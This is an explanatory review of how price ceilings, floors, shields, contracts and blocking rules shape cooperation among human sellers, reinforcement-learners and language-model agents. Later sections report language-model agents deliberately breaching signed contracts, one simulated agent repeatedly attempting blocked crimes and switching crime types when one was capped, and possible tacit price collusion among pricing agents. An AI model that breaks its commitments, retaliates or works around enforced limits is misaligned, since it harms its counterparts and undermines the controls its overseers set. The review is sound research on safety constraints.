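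Suppose two sellers with no costs compete each round for one customer, who will pay up to 100. The cheaper seller gets the sale, and they split the revenue if their prices are equal. If both charge *p*, each earns *p*/2 per round. A seller who slightly undercuts the other earns almost *p* in that round and then nothing in the price war that follows. The sellers can sustain a high price if their discount factor is at least 1/2, by the formula for repeated games. This threshold is the same for every *p*, so it doesn't single out one high price, but a price ceiling of 60 gives the sellers a natural one to choose.

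If the discount factor is below 1/2, the sellers can't sustain any high price, so the ceiling can't help them coordinate on one. It can help sellers who are already able to collude, but it doesn't remove the temptation to undercut.

Credit cards in the United States provide the best-known field evidence. Between 1975 and 1982, roughly half of banks charged 18% interest, the legal maximum they faced. This alone doesn't prove collusion. A bank may charge the maximum because it would like to charge more, in which case the ceiling is holding its rate down, as intended.

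Knittel and Stango (2003), in *Price Ceilings as Focal Points for Tacit Collusion*, used a statistical model to distinguish banks that matched a binding ceiling from banks that colluded at a non-binding one. They conclude that tacit collusion at state ceilings was common in the early 1980s but became harder to sustain by the end of the decade, as banks in the card market increasingly competed across state lines.

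An earlier working paper, *Price ceilings as focal points for tacit collusion*, reports that well over half of the card issuers that faced a ceiling matched it. Collusion was less likely where the ceiling was higher or demand was strong, and more likely in states where a few issuers dominated the market or when costs were higher. Higher costs would also make a ceiling more likely to bind, so the case for collusion relies heavily on the model's ability to distinguish collusion from a binding ceiling.

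Gasoline prices show a similar pattern. The blog post *When Price Ceilings Become Price Targets* quotes a study of weekly prices in eight cities in eastern Canada from 1999 to 2007. The study compared cities in the Atlantic provinces, which introduced price ceilings, with cities in Ontario and Quebec and found that the ceilings were associated with higher prices. Its authors suggest that the ceilings may have acted as focal points, but they couldn't confirm collusion without data on individual firms.

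Laboratory experiments have not reproduced the effect. *Price ceilings as focal points?* (2009) compared experimental markets with and without a ceiling and found lower prices in those with one. The results were close to the equilibrium of a market played only once, so there was little sign of collusion that a ceiling could have helped.

Earlier experiments may have found no focal-point effect because their market conditions made collusion too difficult. Engelmann and Müller (2011), in *Collusion through price ceilings?*, therefore designed markets to make the effect as likely as possible. They still found none, and collusion was as unlikely with a ceiling as without one. They argue that researchers may need to reinterpret the field studies.

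Both sets of results could be correct. Banks in the same state had years to learn how their rivals responded, while people in a laboratory session have an hour or two. The banks may already have been able to sustain a high rate and needed only to agree on which rate, whereas the laboratory sellers rarely colluded at all. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a ceiling doesn't create collusion by itself, but weaker evidence about how a ceiling affects sellers who can already collude.

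Pricing agents that meet the same rivals thousands of times could behave more like the banks than the laboratory sellers. A developer who gives such agents a maximum price, perhaps to stop them from exploiting customers, should check whether prices start to cluster at that maximum. This could happen without any human motive, as long as the agents value future profits enough not to undercut their rivals and have some tendency to treat the limit as a target.

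### Price floors and the attraction of a safe payoff

A price floor forbids sellers to charge less than a certain amount. In theory this helps sellers who compete on price, because they can't drive each other below the floor. But in an experiment by Dufwenberg, Gneezy and colleagues (2002), *Price Floors and Competition*, sellers earned lower joint profits with a floor. This happened in markets with two sellers, but not in markets with four.

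The two-seller example shows how a floor could backfire. Suppose the lowest possible price is 2, and each seller earns 1 if both charge it. A seller can instead try charging 50, hoping the other also charges a high price. If the other charges either exactly 2 or something above 50, trying 50 is worthwhile when the chance of the higher price is above about 2%. If a floor raises the lowest price to 10, so that each seller earns 5 when both charge it, that chance must be above about 11%.

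Competition hurts sellers less when there is a floor, so they have less reason to risk charging more. Without the floor, they have almost nothing to lose by trying higher prices, and if both do, prices can end up high. Dufwenberg and colleagues tested a model in which players make errors, but make expensive errors less often. The model explained some but not all of the results. The data also supported a complementary explanation based on how "threatening" an equilibrium is.

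The number of sellers matters because larger groups find it much harder to keep prices high. In related experiments without a floor, Dufwenberg and Gneezy (2000) found that winning prices fell to the competitive level by the tenth round with three or four sellers, but stayed higher with two. Groups of four therefore show little voluntary restraint that a floor could undermine.

A similar problem can occur when a safety rule improves the bad equilibrium of a game. Suppose a developer guarantees hunters 3 instead of 2 when both hunt hare. Hunting hare then earns 3 whatever the other hunter does, so the chance that the other hunts stag must be above 67%, rather than 60%, for stag to be the better choice. The guarantee protects the hunters but makes them less likely to attempt the hunt that would earn them 5 each. An escrow that protects a hunter who goes for stag alone makes them more likely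 to attempt it.

This finding could well apply to software too. Learning algorithms usually try actions that don't look best at first, and many try an action less often as its apparent disadvantage grows. A floor under the payoff from not cooperating could discourage that experimentation, much as it seems to have done with the human sellers.

### Minimum effort and the hidden cost of control

People sometimes do less when a minimum is required of them than they would have done voluntarily. The standard example is a 2006 experiment by Falk and Kosfeld, which *Hidden Costs of Control* (Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer, 2010) describes in detail and repeats. One player, the agent, received 120 units of money and decided how much to transfer to another, the principal, who received two units for every unit the agent gave up. Before the agent decided, the principal could either require a small minimum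 transfer or set no minimum.

A selfish agent transfers nothing when left free and exactly the minimum when one is imposed, so a principal facing such agents should always impose a minimum. In Falk and Kosfeld's experiment, imposing a minimum of 5 or 10 units made principals worse off. Most agents transferred less when controlled than when trusted. Most principals seem to have anticipated this and left the agents free. With a minimum of 20, the loss of goodwill roughly offset the gain from preventing very low transfers.

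Ploner and colleagues repeated the experiment with the two lower minimums, using 364 students in two samples from Jena, Germany, and one from Trento, Italy. They used the original instructions and nearly the same software. Some agents gave less when controlled, but the reductions were mostly small. Contrary to the original result, they seldom outweighed what the principal gained from imposing the minimum.

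A minimum can raise total giving in one group and lower it in another, even if generous people react the same way in both. Suppose generous agents would give 40 units when free and 25 when controlled, while selfish agents always give as little as possible. A minimum of 10 gains 10 units from each selfish agent and loses 15 from each generous one, so it raises the total only if more than 60% of agents are selfish. If generous agents react the same way to a minimum of 20, it raises the total when more than 43% are selfish. Small differences in the share of selfish agents between groups of students can therefore reverse the result, and a higher minimum can raise giving in a group where a lower one reduces it.

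Ploner and colleagues conclude that the characteristics of the original participants explain Falk and Kosfeld's results. Their comparisons offer some support for this. Among students with economics training, the Italians were significantly less averse to control than the Germans, but among students in other subjects the difference was not significant. The comparisons don't show exactly what made the original participants react so strongly.

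Whether people were paid for their decisions also affected how they responded to control. After the game, participants in the new experiments read descriptions of workplaces and said how motivated they would feel. They reported much the same dislike of control as people in the original study, though they had shown little of it when playing for money. Ploner and colleagues then ran the game with another 228 people who received a fixed fee whatever they chose, and the loss from control again outweighed the benefit.

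A language model that learns from human writing might reproduce what people say they would do when controlled, which is a poor guide to what people do when they have something to lose. Experiments with people can't show whether a model has learned to react this way.

The effect of a limit also depends on who imposes it. In one of Falk and Kosfeld's additional treatments, the experimenters required a minimum of 10 in every case, so the principal had no choice. The negative effect disappeared, presumably because the minimum was no longer a sign of the principal's distrust. In other experiments, the effect also disappeared when a binding minimum applied to both parties. A limit that a developer builds into every agent is more like these cases than like a minimum that one player chooses for another.

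But a minimum may reduce giving even when neither player chose it. Ploner and colleagues describe an experiment by Eckel, Grossman and Johnston in which people divided $20 between themselves and a charity. The experimenters forced some to give at least $2 and others at least $5. To make the groups comparable, they counted any donation below $5 in the first group as $5. After this adjustment, the average donation was slightly higher in the first group, so the larger minimum seems to have displaced some voluntary giving.

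This reaction occurs only if the one being controlled is willing to give more than required, and control weakens that willingness. An agent trained only to maximize its own payoff has no such willingness, so a minimum can only raise its contribution. It could still be caught in Braess's paradox, which doesn't depend on willingness to give. The reaction is more likely when software sets limits for people. An AI purchasing agent that demands a minimum level of service from a human contractor might get that minimum but lose some of the extra effort the contractor would have made freely.

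## What do learning algorithms do under shields?

A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error, repeating the actions that earned it more reward. A rule can therefore affect it only by changing which actions it tries or how much reward they earn, not by making it resent being controlled. Chatterji and Acar tested how shields affect cooperation by putting them on learning agents in the stag hunt and several other games.

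### How a shield changes an agent's choices

The simplest shields block unsafe actions outright. Chatterji and Acar use a probabilistic shield, which makes each action less likely in proportion to its risk. The agent's policy gives every action *a* a probability π(*a*), and the designer writes a short logic program that estimates the probability that the action is safe. The shield multiplies the two numbers for each action and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

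π⁺(*a*) = π(*a*) × P(safe | *a*) / Σ [π(*b*) × P(safe | *b*)],

where the sum runs over all the actions *b* open to the agent.

Suppose a hunter's policy chooses stag 20% of the time and hare 80%, and the shield rates stag as certainly safe and hare as 25% safe. Multiplying each choice's probability by its safety rating gives 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for stag and 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 for hare, so after rescaling, the hunter chooses each half the time. If the shield rates hare as 0% safe, the hunter always chooses stag, however small its original probability of choosing stag.

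In this example, the soft shield divides the odds of hare by four. A learner that keeps earning more from hare can largely undo this by strengthening its underlying preference for hare. If its policy chooses hare 99% of the time without the shield, it still chooses hare 96% of the time with it. Reweighting alone is therefore not enough to hold such a learner back, and the training method also penalizes policies that the shield rates as unsafe. Chatterji and Acar prove that shielding never lowers a policy's expected safety as measured by the shield, but the policy can still take individual unsafe actions.

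In theory, a soft shield could determine which equilibrium agents learn if it acts early enough. Two untrained hunters who each choose stag or hare with equal probability learn to hunt hare, because it pays more at those odds. If both have a shield that rates hare as 50% safe, each hunts stag two thirds of the time at first. Stag then earns 3 on average and hare 2.67, so learning also pushes them toward stag, and the designer could eventually remove the shields. The shield that produced full cooperation in the experiment was much stronger.

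### Stag hunt and Centipede

Chatterji and Acar trained pairs of agents on the stag hunt and averaged the results over five random seeds. Each agent learned separately with PPO, a standard algorithm that raises the probability of actions that turn out better than expected. Without shields, the agents settled on hare and earned 1.99 per round, compared with 5.00 when they had shields with the rule "do not play hare".

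Another shield was meant to steer agents toward the mixed equilibrium, in which each hunter chooses stag 60% of the time. It compared an agent's last 50 actions with that rate. Agents with this shield hunted stag 58% of the time and earned 2.57, close to the predicted 2.6, though their results varied widely.

This would be good evidence that a shield can steer agents without dictating their actions, but it is unclear why the shield worked. The appendix defines each action's risk as the gap between how often the agent has chosen it and how often it should. With only two actions, these gaps are always the same size, because an agent that hunts stag 10 percentage points too often hunts hare 10 points too rarely. Both actions then get the same safety rating, and the reweighting formula changes nothing. The code may do something the appendix doesn't describe.

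In Centipede, two players take turns choosing whether to continue or stop. A pot starts at 1 and grows by 2 each time a player continues. A player who stops gets half the pot plus 1, and the other gets half the pot minus 1. If neither player stops, they split the final pot and earn 100.5 each. PPO agents without shields averaged about 42, with a standard deviation of 37, because they only occasionally learned to play to the end. Agents with a "do not stop" shield earned 100.5 from the start of training.

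Agents using Q-learning, which estimates how much each action will earn, averaged a reward of about 35 without shields and 100.5 with them. Chatterji and Acar attribute the low reward without shields to poor exploration. When both players choose at random, they get through a pair of turns only a quarter of the time, so they reach the fourth pair once in 64 games. They rarely see a large pot, while stopping early brings a small, reliable reward.

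Under the rules used here, selfish players in Centipede have an equilibrium in which they continue to the end, as well as the standard one in which they stop at once. Usually the last player gains by stopping, so the one before should stop first, and so on back to the start. Here the pot stands at 199 before the final turn, and the last player gets half of that plus 1, or 100.5, whether they stop or continue. As in the stag hunt, the shield takes the players to an outcome that neither would gain by leaving.

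### A stag hunt with movement

Chatterji and Acar also built a stag hunt on a grid of 25 squares with one stag and two plants. Two agents that reach the stag at the same moment earn 10 each, while one that attacks it alone loses 2. Either agent can earn 2 by picking a plant alone. They tested a weak shield, which directs an agent to attack when both agents are next to the stag, and a strong one, which also directs it to walk toward the stag and wait there for its partner.

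| Shield | Successful hunts per episode | Failed solo hunts | Plants picked | Reward per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 5.5 | 18.7 | 13.7 |
| Weak | 12.8 | 14.3 | 18.7 | 68.5 |
| Strong | 77.3 | 11.1 | 11.3 | 386.9 |

The rewards are consistent with 77 successes only if each shared hunt counts once for each hunter, so there were about 39 shared hunts. By either count, the strong shield produced six times as many as the weak one.

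Both shields at least doubled the number of failed solo hunts, but the agents also attempted far more hunts. The share that failed dropped from 98% without a shield to 53% with the weak one and 13% with the strong one. Counting failed solo hunts as accidents would therefore make the shields look harmful. Cooperating exposes an agent to its partner's mistakes, so a safety measure based only on the number of accidents can penalize cooperation.

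The weak shield is the more interesting test of whether agents can learn to cooperate, because it leaves them free most of the time and they still had to reach the stag without the shield's help. But they picked as many plants as agents with no shield did, so they may not have learned to seek out the stag. The shield may just have turned chance meetings beside the stag into hunts.

### Can shielded agents change the others?

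Chatterji and Acar used a public goods game with five agents to test whether a few shielded agents can influence the rest. Each agent keeps its coins or contributes them to a pool. The pool is multiplied by a factor that varies from round to round around an average μ, then split equally. When μ is between 1 and 5, contributing helps the group but leaves the contributor worse off, because it gets back only μ/5 of each coin. The shield makes an agent always contribute.

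Cooperation and average reward rose with the number of shielded agents when μ was between 1 and 5. This alone doesn't show that the shielded agents influenced the others. If *k* agents contribute and the others keep their coins, the average agent gets 1 + (*k*/5)(μ − 1) per coin. At μ = 2.5, each additional shielded agent raises the average by 0.3 even if no other agent changes its behavior, but loses half of every coin it contributes.

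The comparison between training methods is more informative. In one version, each agent had its own neural networks. In another, the agents shared the network that estimates future rewards, and in a third, they also shared the network that chooses actions. Sharing both networks produced at least as much cooperation as the other versions, regardless of how many agents were shielded.

This happens because the agents share a network, so training a shielded agent also changes how the unshielded agents choose. The unshielded agents then cooperate more, even when cooperating is bad for them. At μ = 0.5, the group loses half of every coin an agent contributes. Agents that shared both networks still contributed the most, and average rewards fell as the number of shielded agents rose.

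Stag hunts on the five-agent grid similarly became more common as more agents had the strong shield. With only two of the five shielded, agents that shared both networks did much better than the others. Here an unshielded agent also has its own reason to join the hunt, since hunting stag earns more reward once others do it. A developer that trains all its agents on one network could therefore shield some of them and influence the rest. Agents from other developers don't share that network, so they would change only if cooperating earned them more reward.

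### Do shields select equilibria?

Chatterji and Acar describe their shields as a mechanism for equilibrium selection. This is true of the stag hunt in the sense that the agents reach an equilibrium, mutual stag hunting. But two agents that can't hunt hare will earn 5 each whatever they learn, so the designer has selected the equilibrium before training starts. This shielded result would be the same with any random seed. More seeds would improve the estimates for the unshielded agents, especially in Centipede, where results varied so widely that five runs give only a rough average.

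A better test, which Chatterji and Acar do not report, would be to remove the shields after training. If the agents kept hunting stag, the shields would have led them to an equilibrium that they could sustain on their own. The agents might stop hunting stag, even though neither would gain by switching alone. A strict shield makes an agent hunt stag whatever its underlying policy would choose, so the agent may never learn to prefer stag.

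In other cases, the shields enforce outcomes that are not equilibria. In a two-agent version of the public goods game, the shield estimates the average multiplier, μ, from experience and favors contributing if the estimate is at least 1. Designing this shield requires less advance knowledge than specifying the right action. But a contributor gets back only μ/2 of each coin, so when μ is 1.5, a selfish agent that considers only the average would rather keep its coins. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, and the shield helps only while it is in force.

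The same shield can also make agents miss rounds in which contributing is worthwhile. When μ was 0.5, it correctly steered them toward keeping their coins, but they earned slightly less than unshielded agents. In about 7% of rounds, the multiplier exceeds 2, and even a selfish agent benefits from contributing. Unshielded agents could see the current multiplier and contribute in those rounds.

### Rules about combinations of actions

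*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) introduces a centralized shield that enforces joint rules by checking all the agents' intended actions together. If the combination is unsafe, the shield changes as few agents' actions as possible to make it safe, and penalizes those agents so that they learn to avoid unsafe combinations.

In one of their examples, two robots are side by side, and each can move left, move right or stay put. If the left robot stays and the right one moves left, they collide, so the shield makes the right one stay. If they move toward each other, the shield can prevent a collision by changing only one robot's action, but it must make that robot move the other way. Reversing either robot would work, so whoever programs the shield has to choose which one.

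The work needed to build a centralized shield grows exponentially with the number of agents. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues also propose factored shields, each of which covers part of the environment and checks whichever agents are there. Both kinds kept agents safe throughout training in six test problems without making them worse at their tasks, and factored shields could handle more agents. But every shield has to see the actions of all the agents in its part of the environment.

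Without a common shield, each agent needs its own, which must guarantee safety whatever the other agents do. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) illustrates the drawback with two agents that each choose 0 or 1. Only (1, 1) is unsafe, just as two cars may be in danger only if both drive on. Neither shield can ever allow 1, because the other agent might also choose 1, so the team cannot choose (1, 0) even if that is its best safe option.

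Adalat and colleagues describe a less restrictive earlier method by Melcer, Amato and Tripakis. It starts from one safe combination of actions and permits more actions as long as every combination of permitted actions remains safe. If it starts from (1, 0), the first agent can choose freely and the second must stay at 0, while starting from (0, 1) reverses these roles. An arbitrary starting point can therefore determine which agent always yields.

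Contracts make this choice explicit. The second agent's contract might require it to always choose 0, so the first agent's shield can permit 1. Before training, software checks that the contracts together guarantee safety and that every agent always has a permitted action. During training, another program tries the contracts that passed and increasingly uses the ones that earn the team the most reward.

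One of the test tasks shows why agents need to rely on each other's promises. Two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third runs through to a goal. The safety rule requires that the runner always have a way back until it reaches the goal. Because the other two might walk away, the runner's shield keeps it from going through unless a contract makes them stay.

Adalat and colleagues tested contracts on six tasks, with three runs of each. In three of the tasks, no set of independent shields could enforce the chosen safety rule. In the other three, agents using contracts earned more reward than agents using independent shields, and almost as much as agents under a centralized shield. A team using contracts can reach its best safe behavior only if an approved contract permits it, and the search may approve few contracts. In one task, it approved only 22 of 12,001 candidates.

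Agents can sometimes earn more reward under a stricter contract, because they have less to coordinate. The program scores contracts by the team's total reward, which works best when all agents share a single reward, a setting Amato calls cooperative learning. If each agent maximizes only its own reward, an agent that always has to yield may have good reason to reject the contract that is best for the team.

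### Safe but stuck

Even agents that share a reward can settle on a poor outcome while following a joint rule. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (Li and Azizan, 2024), agents improve their policies one at a time. At each turn, an agent chooses the best action that keeps the group safe, given what the others are currently doing. This saves computation. Five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 combinations of actions, but checking one agent at a time requires only 50 comparisons.

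Li and Azizan prove that this process converges to a generalized Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can increase the shared reward by changing only its own policy within the rule. They point out that this equilibrium may not be the best outcome for the team. Suppose two stag hunters share their combined payoff and both start with hare, for a total of 4. If one switches to stag, the total falls to 2, so neither switches, even though switching together would raise the total to 10.

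The same problem affects what the agents learn about safety. Some situations look safe but make a later violation unavoidable, as when a car is moving too fast to stop in time. The method therefore also trains a separate set of policies to find situations from which the group can stay safe indefinitely. The situations it finds can depend on the starting policies and the order in which the agents learn, so two teams with the same rule and goal could end up with different amounts of freedom to act.

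### When constraints keep agents from discovering cooperation

Learning agents have to try cooperating before they can learn that it brings more reward, and a constraint can make them much less likely to try. *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration* (Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues, 2024) studies tasks in which simulated rovers must observe a site together without colliding too often. Some sites require four rovers at once. If each of the four is at the right place 10% of the time, independently of the others, all four are there together 1 time in 10,000. If a limit on collisions makes each rover go there half as often, this falls to 1 in 160,000.

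In one of two other tasks, the agents had to reach a landmark while an adversary pushed them away, and in the other they had to catch a faster opponent. Agents trained with ordinary constraints sometimes learned to stay still, which avoided collisions but failed the task.

A standard way to encourage exploration is to reward agents for acting more randomly. In a rover task with a strict limit on collisions, this method performed worst of those compared. Random movements make collisions more likely, and the penalty for exceeding the limit kept growing. Aydeniz and colleagues instead reward agents for reaching situations they haven't seen before. Over ten runs per method, their rovers performed about as well as rovers with no constraint and had about half as many collisions.

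The paper also compares a limit for each agent with a single limit for the whole team. The team limit worked better for larger groups of rovers, possibly because agents then train on information about everyone's actions. The choice made no clear difference in the two tasks with an opponent.

In Centipede, the shield improved exploration because it forbade stopping, which had kept agents from reaching the larger rewards. A collision limit can hinder exploration by discouraging agents from approaching one another when the task requires them to meet. Before training, a developer can check whether reaching the cooperative outcome requires agents to pass through situations that the constraint penalizes. If it does, the developer may need to reward exploration or let the agents practice in a simulator, where collisions do no damage.

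## Do language-model agents cooperate more when rules bind them?

Unlike the learning agents under shields, a language model may cooperate without a rule, because its training text includes a great deal about cooperation and its developer has usually trained it to be considerate. Whether a rule is worth adding depends on how often the model already cooperates and how easily that rate changes.

### Cooperation without added rules

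*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, most of them lasting ten rounds. The prompts stated the payoffs and the number of rounds, and gave the actions neutral names such as J and F. The models had fairly similar coordination scores, but cooperation ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models were not consistently more cooperative. Cooperation fell from 50.3% (GPT-4o Mini) to 1.5% among OpenAI's small models, while it rose from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's Flash models.

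The last round is especially informative because nobody can punish a defection afterward. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine but never in round ten. Gemini 3.1 Pro also dropped to zero. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, compared with 10% to 20% for people. Affonso suggests that the Claude models may treat cooperation as an end in itself, but concedes that they may not reason backward from the last round.

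The models may also just be copying their partners. Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after a partner cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a partner defected. Some of its partners were programs that always defect. If those rates held in round ten, it would cooperate 57% of the time if about 60% of its partners had cooperated in round nine, so its willingness to cooperate with a cooperative partner may not have dropped. These figures are rough because the largest models played each game only once against each fixed strategy.

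In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 1,535 written scenarios, such as one in which two rival states decide whether to limit autonomous weapons. Each model played both sides. The models reached the outcome with the highest total payoff in 61% of scenarios overall. The rate was 47% in prisoner's dilemmas, 57% in stag hunts and 77% in Chicken games.

When the prompt also listed the payoffs as numbers, the models played more self-interestedly. In the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, they played the equilibrium 7.7 percentage points more often and reached the best outcome for the group 10.6 points less often. When the prompt gave only the payoffs, without the story, they played the equilibrium in 91% of prisoner's dilemmas.

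Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly reacted to the numbers, but its behavior still depends on the setting. It cooperated in 75% of Cobben and colleagues' prisoner's dilemmas and about 70% of the time in Affonso's repeated games. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told it to maximize its own points in dilemmas played once, and it defected almost every time. The three tests also differ in other ways, but a user who tells an agent to get them the best deal gives it a similar instruction.

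In some older open models, cooperation depends on the names of the actions. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) found that three models with 32 to 72 billion parameters always cooperated in a repeated prisoner's dilemma when they had to answer immediately. The effect disappeared when neutral labels replaced the words "Cooperate" and "Defect". Meta's Llama-3-70B defected almost every time when it had to reason step by step first. A large model also stopped cooperating when it was paired with a smaller one that defected.

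More recent models still differ widely in how much they cooperate. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) tests agents in two simulated orchards. In the first, somebody has to do unrewarded cleaning, and in the second, everyone has to leave apples to regrow. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning, and it kept the second orchard productive for much longer than the other models. OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna cleaned less in later trials and earned less. No model fully solved either problem. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compares models with people in the prisoner's dilemma. People typically cooperate 20% to 50% of the time, while every model it tested cooperated far more than that or not at all.

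A trained disposition is therefore a reason to expect a particular model to cooperate in a particular setting, but it isn't a constraint. An upgrade, a new instruction or a table of payoffs can change it, and the developers of the other agents can't prevent that.

### Mediators and contracts

Tewolde and colleagues tested what happens when agents can bind themselves. Six models, each told to maximize its own points, played four dilemmas. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players get 2 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. The other games were a public goods game with three players, a trust game in which one player can invest and the other can share the return, and the traveler's dilemma, in which two players each name a price and both receive the lower one, but whoever named it also takes 2 from the other.

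Tewolde and colleagues then added one of four mechanisms to each game. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earn more become more common.

| Mechanism | Average payoff, all six models equally common | Average payoff after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
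| New partner each round, with the partner's recent record | 0.32 | – |
| The same, with the records of the partner's past partners | 0.23 | – |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

A mediator adds a third choice, which is to let a trusted program play on the agent's behalf. The program announces its plan in advance. Suppose it will cooperate if both players delegate to it and defect if only one does. A player's payoffs are then:

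| The player's choice | Other delegates | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Cooperate | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Whatever the other player does, delegating to the mediator is at least as good as any other choice, and if both players delegate, they cooperate. The mediator achieves cooperation in one round, while grim trigger needs many, because the mediator's action is set after it is known whether the other player has delegated.

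Like a promise to pay for cooperation, a contract keeps the original two actions but changes their payoffs. For example, if a lone defector must pay the other player 2, each player gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does.

An agent can refuse both mechanisms, and neither forbids anything at the outset. But an agent that has delegated can't defect against another that has also delegated, and an agent that has accepted a contract can't avoid the payment. These restrictions are voluntary and depend on the other agents accepting them too, like the conditional commitments that work in Chicken. They don't guarantee cooperation, because universal defection is still an equilibrium under all four mechanisms.

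Contracts and mediators probably worked best because one competent agent could solve the problem for everyone. Each agent proposed a contract or a mediator's plan, and then they all voted. In most of the games, at least one proposal won every agent's approval 70% to 90% of the time. In the public goods game, 94% of proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting regardless of what the others did, which left agents under those contracts with an easy decision. Mediators did slightly worse than contracts because two weaker models, GPT-4o and a small Qwen model, often failed to delegate even when delegating was clearly their best choice.

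With repeated play, each agent has to find a good strategy for itself and trust its partner to have done the same. Repeated play worked fairly well with a fixed partner. In this prisoner's dilemma, grim trigger can sustain cooperation only if the chance of another round is at least (3 − 2)/(3 − 1), or 1/2. Tewolde and colleagues tried chances from 0.7 to 0.9, all above that minimum, and cooperation was about the same at each.

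Cooperation fell sharply when partners changed every round. An agent can't reward or punish the same partner later in that setting, so cooperating benefits it only if future partners respond to its record. The models defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had just defected. But they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record yet, so a good reputation didn't help an agent. Giving the models more history, which in theory helps them tell a justified defection from a selfish one, slightly reduced cooperation.

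The averages also don't show which models gained from contracts. Before selection, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14 under contracts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.56. A score above 1 means an agent earned more than it would if everyone cooperated, which it can only do at its partners' expense. The two models scored almost the same with mediators, which involve no payments.

### Contracts that exist only on paper

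Cobben and colleagues also tested contracts, which raised the share of scenarios with the best outcome for the group by only 3 percentage points. In Chicken, contracts increased crashes from 6% to 38%, and non-binding messages increased them to 26%. A model that learned the other driver would swerve often drove straight on. Because each model played both sides, both drivers often did this and crashed.

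These results may differ from Tewolde and colleagues' partly because their four dilemmas didn't include Chicken. The contracts also worked differently. Tewolde and colleagues' software applied the agreed payments to the scores. Cobben and colleagues added a paragraph to the prompt describing a binding agreement and then let each model choose freely, so the agreement gave each model information about the other's plans but didn't restrict its own choices.

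Models also break agreements they have signed. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), agents negotiated as customers and suppliers, then decided whether to honor the terms. A preliminary analysis of their reasoning classed 93.6% of customers' breaches and 55.6% of suppliers' breaches as deliberate. Agents were no more compliant when the terms were easy to meet, so difficulty doesn't explain the breaches. They were also quick to retaliate against a partner who broke a contract.

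The mediator did far better in Cobben and colleagues' tests, raising the share of best outcomes from 62% to 93%. It was a correlation device that gave each player a private recommendation, and such a device can't make selfish players cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played once. Yet prisoner's dilemmas made up 32% of the scenarios, so even if every other scenario had the best outcome, at least 78% of the prisoner's dilemmas must have ended in cooperation to reach 93% overall.

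The models must therefore have followed many recommendations that were against their own interests. People in Duffy and Feltovich's experiment soon learned to ignore such recommendations. Developers can use the models' obedience, but it is another trained disposition and could disappear in a model that calculates its own payoff more carefully.

### Blocking harmful actions and penalizing them afterward

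*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) compared blocking harmful actions with penalizing them afterward in 79 preregistered runs of a simulated town. Ten agents moved around, talked, voted and worked for the credits they needed to stay alive. Four of their 39 tools let them commit crimes: punching, intimidating, stealing and burning down buildings. In the second of four studies, crimes also earned the offender influence or credits.

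Under blocking, software refused every attempt to use a crime tool. Under penalties, a victim or witness could report a crime, and the software punished the offender if the report was proven. In one version, the chance of proof matched real police figures from Australia. In the other, a signed record of every action made proof certain. Each condition in the second study had five runs:

| Condition | Crimes | Crimes by agents other than the main offender |
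|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 191 | 39 |
| Penalties, uncertain proof | 267 | 18 |
| Penalties, certain proof | 260 | 9 |
| Blocking | 0 | 0 |

The zero crime count follows from the design, because an agent can't commit a crime that the software blocks. The agents' responses to being blocked are more informative. One agent, Anchor, made 36 of the 37 blocked attempts in this study, so blocking didn't stop it from trying. An earlier study allowed each type of crime up to a limit, and in one run the agents reached the limit on intimidation and switched to punching.

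The second study hardly tested penalties, because victims had to walk to a police station to report a crime and few did. The third study let them report from anywhere. Anchor received 54 of the 57 penalties in that study. The median time between a penalty and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time, and offenders also attacked the agents who had reported them.

This is weaker evidence against penalties than it seems. Anchor's profile told it to create conflict, including through physical confrontations, and it treated a report as more conflict. The penalty was also too small to deter even a selfish agent. Hyland-Wood and colleagues roughly estimate that an act of intimidation earned 80 points of influence, while a proven report took away 210. Since victims and witnesses reported only about a third of crimes, the expected loss was about 69 points even if every report was proven,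 which is less than the gain. At that reporting rate, the penalty would have to exceed about 240 points to make intimidation unprofitable.

The other nine agents may well have responded to penalties. In the second study, their crimes fell from 39 to 18 with uncertain proof and to 9 with certain proof. In the third, they committed 28 crimes with uncertain proof and 11 with certain proof. The prompt also told agents how certain proof was, so either the record or the announcement could explain the difference. Crime counts varied greatly between runs of the same condition, from 2 to 123 in one case, and five runs are too few to confirm an effect.

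All the agents used models from one family, Grok, which Hyland-Wood and colleagues chose because it was the most violent in an earlier simulation. All three researchers have a stake in the outcome, because they helped design the software that did the blocking, and two of them designed the protocol behind the signed record. But they registered their hypotheses in advance, several of which failed, and they reported every run and published their data.

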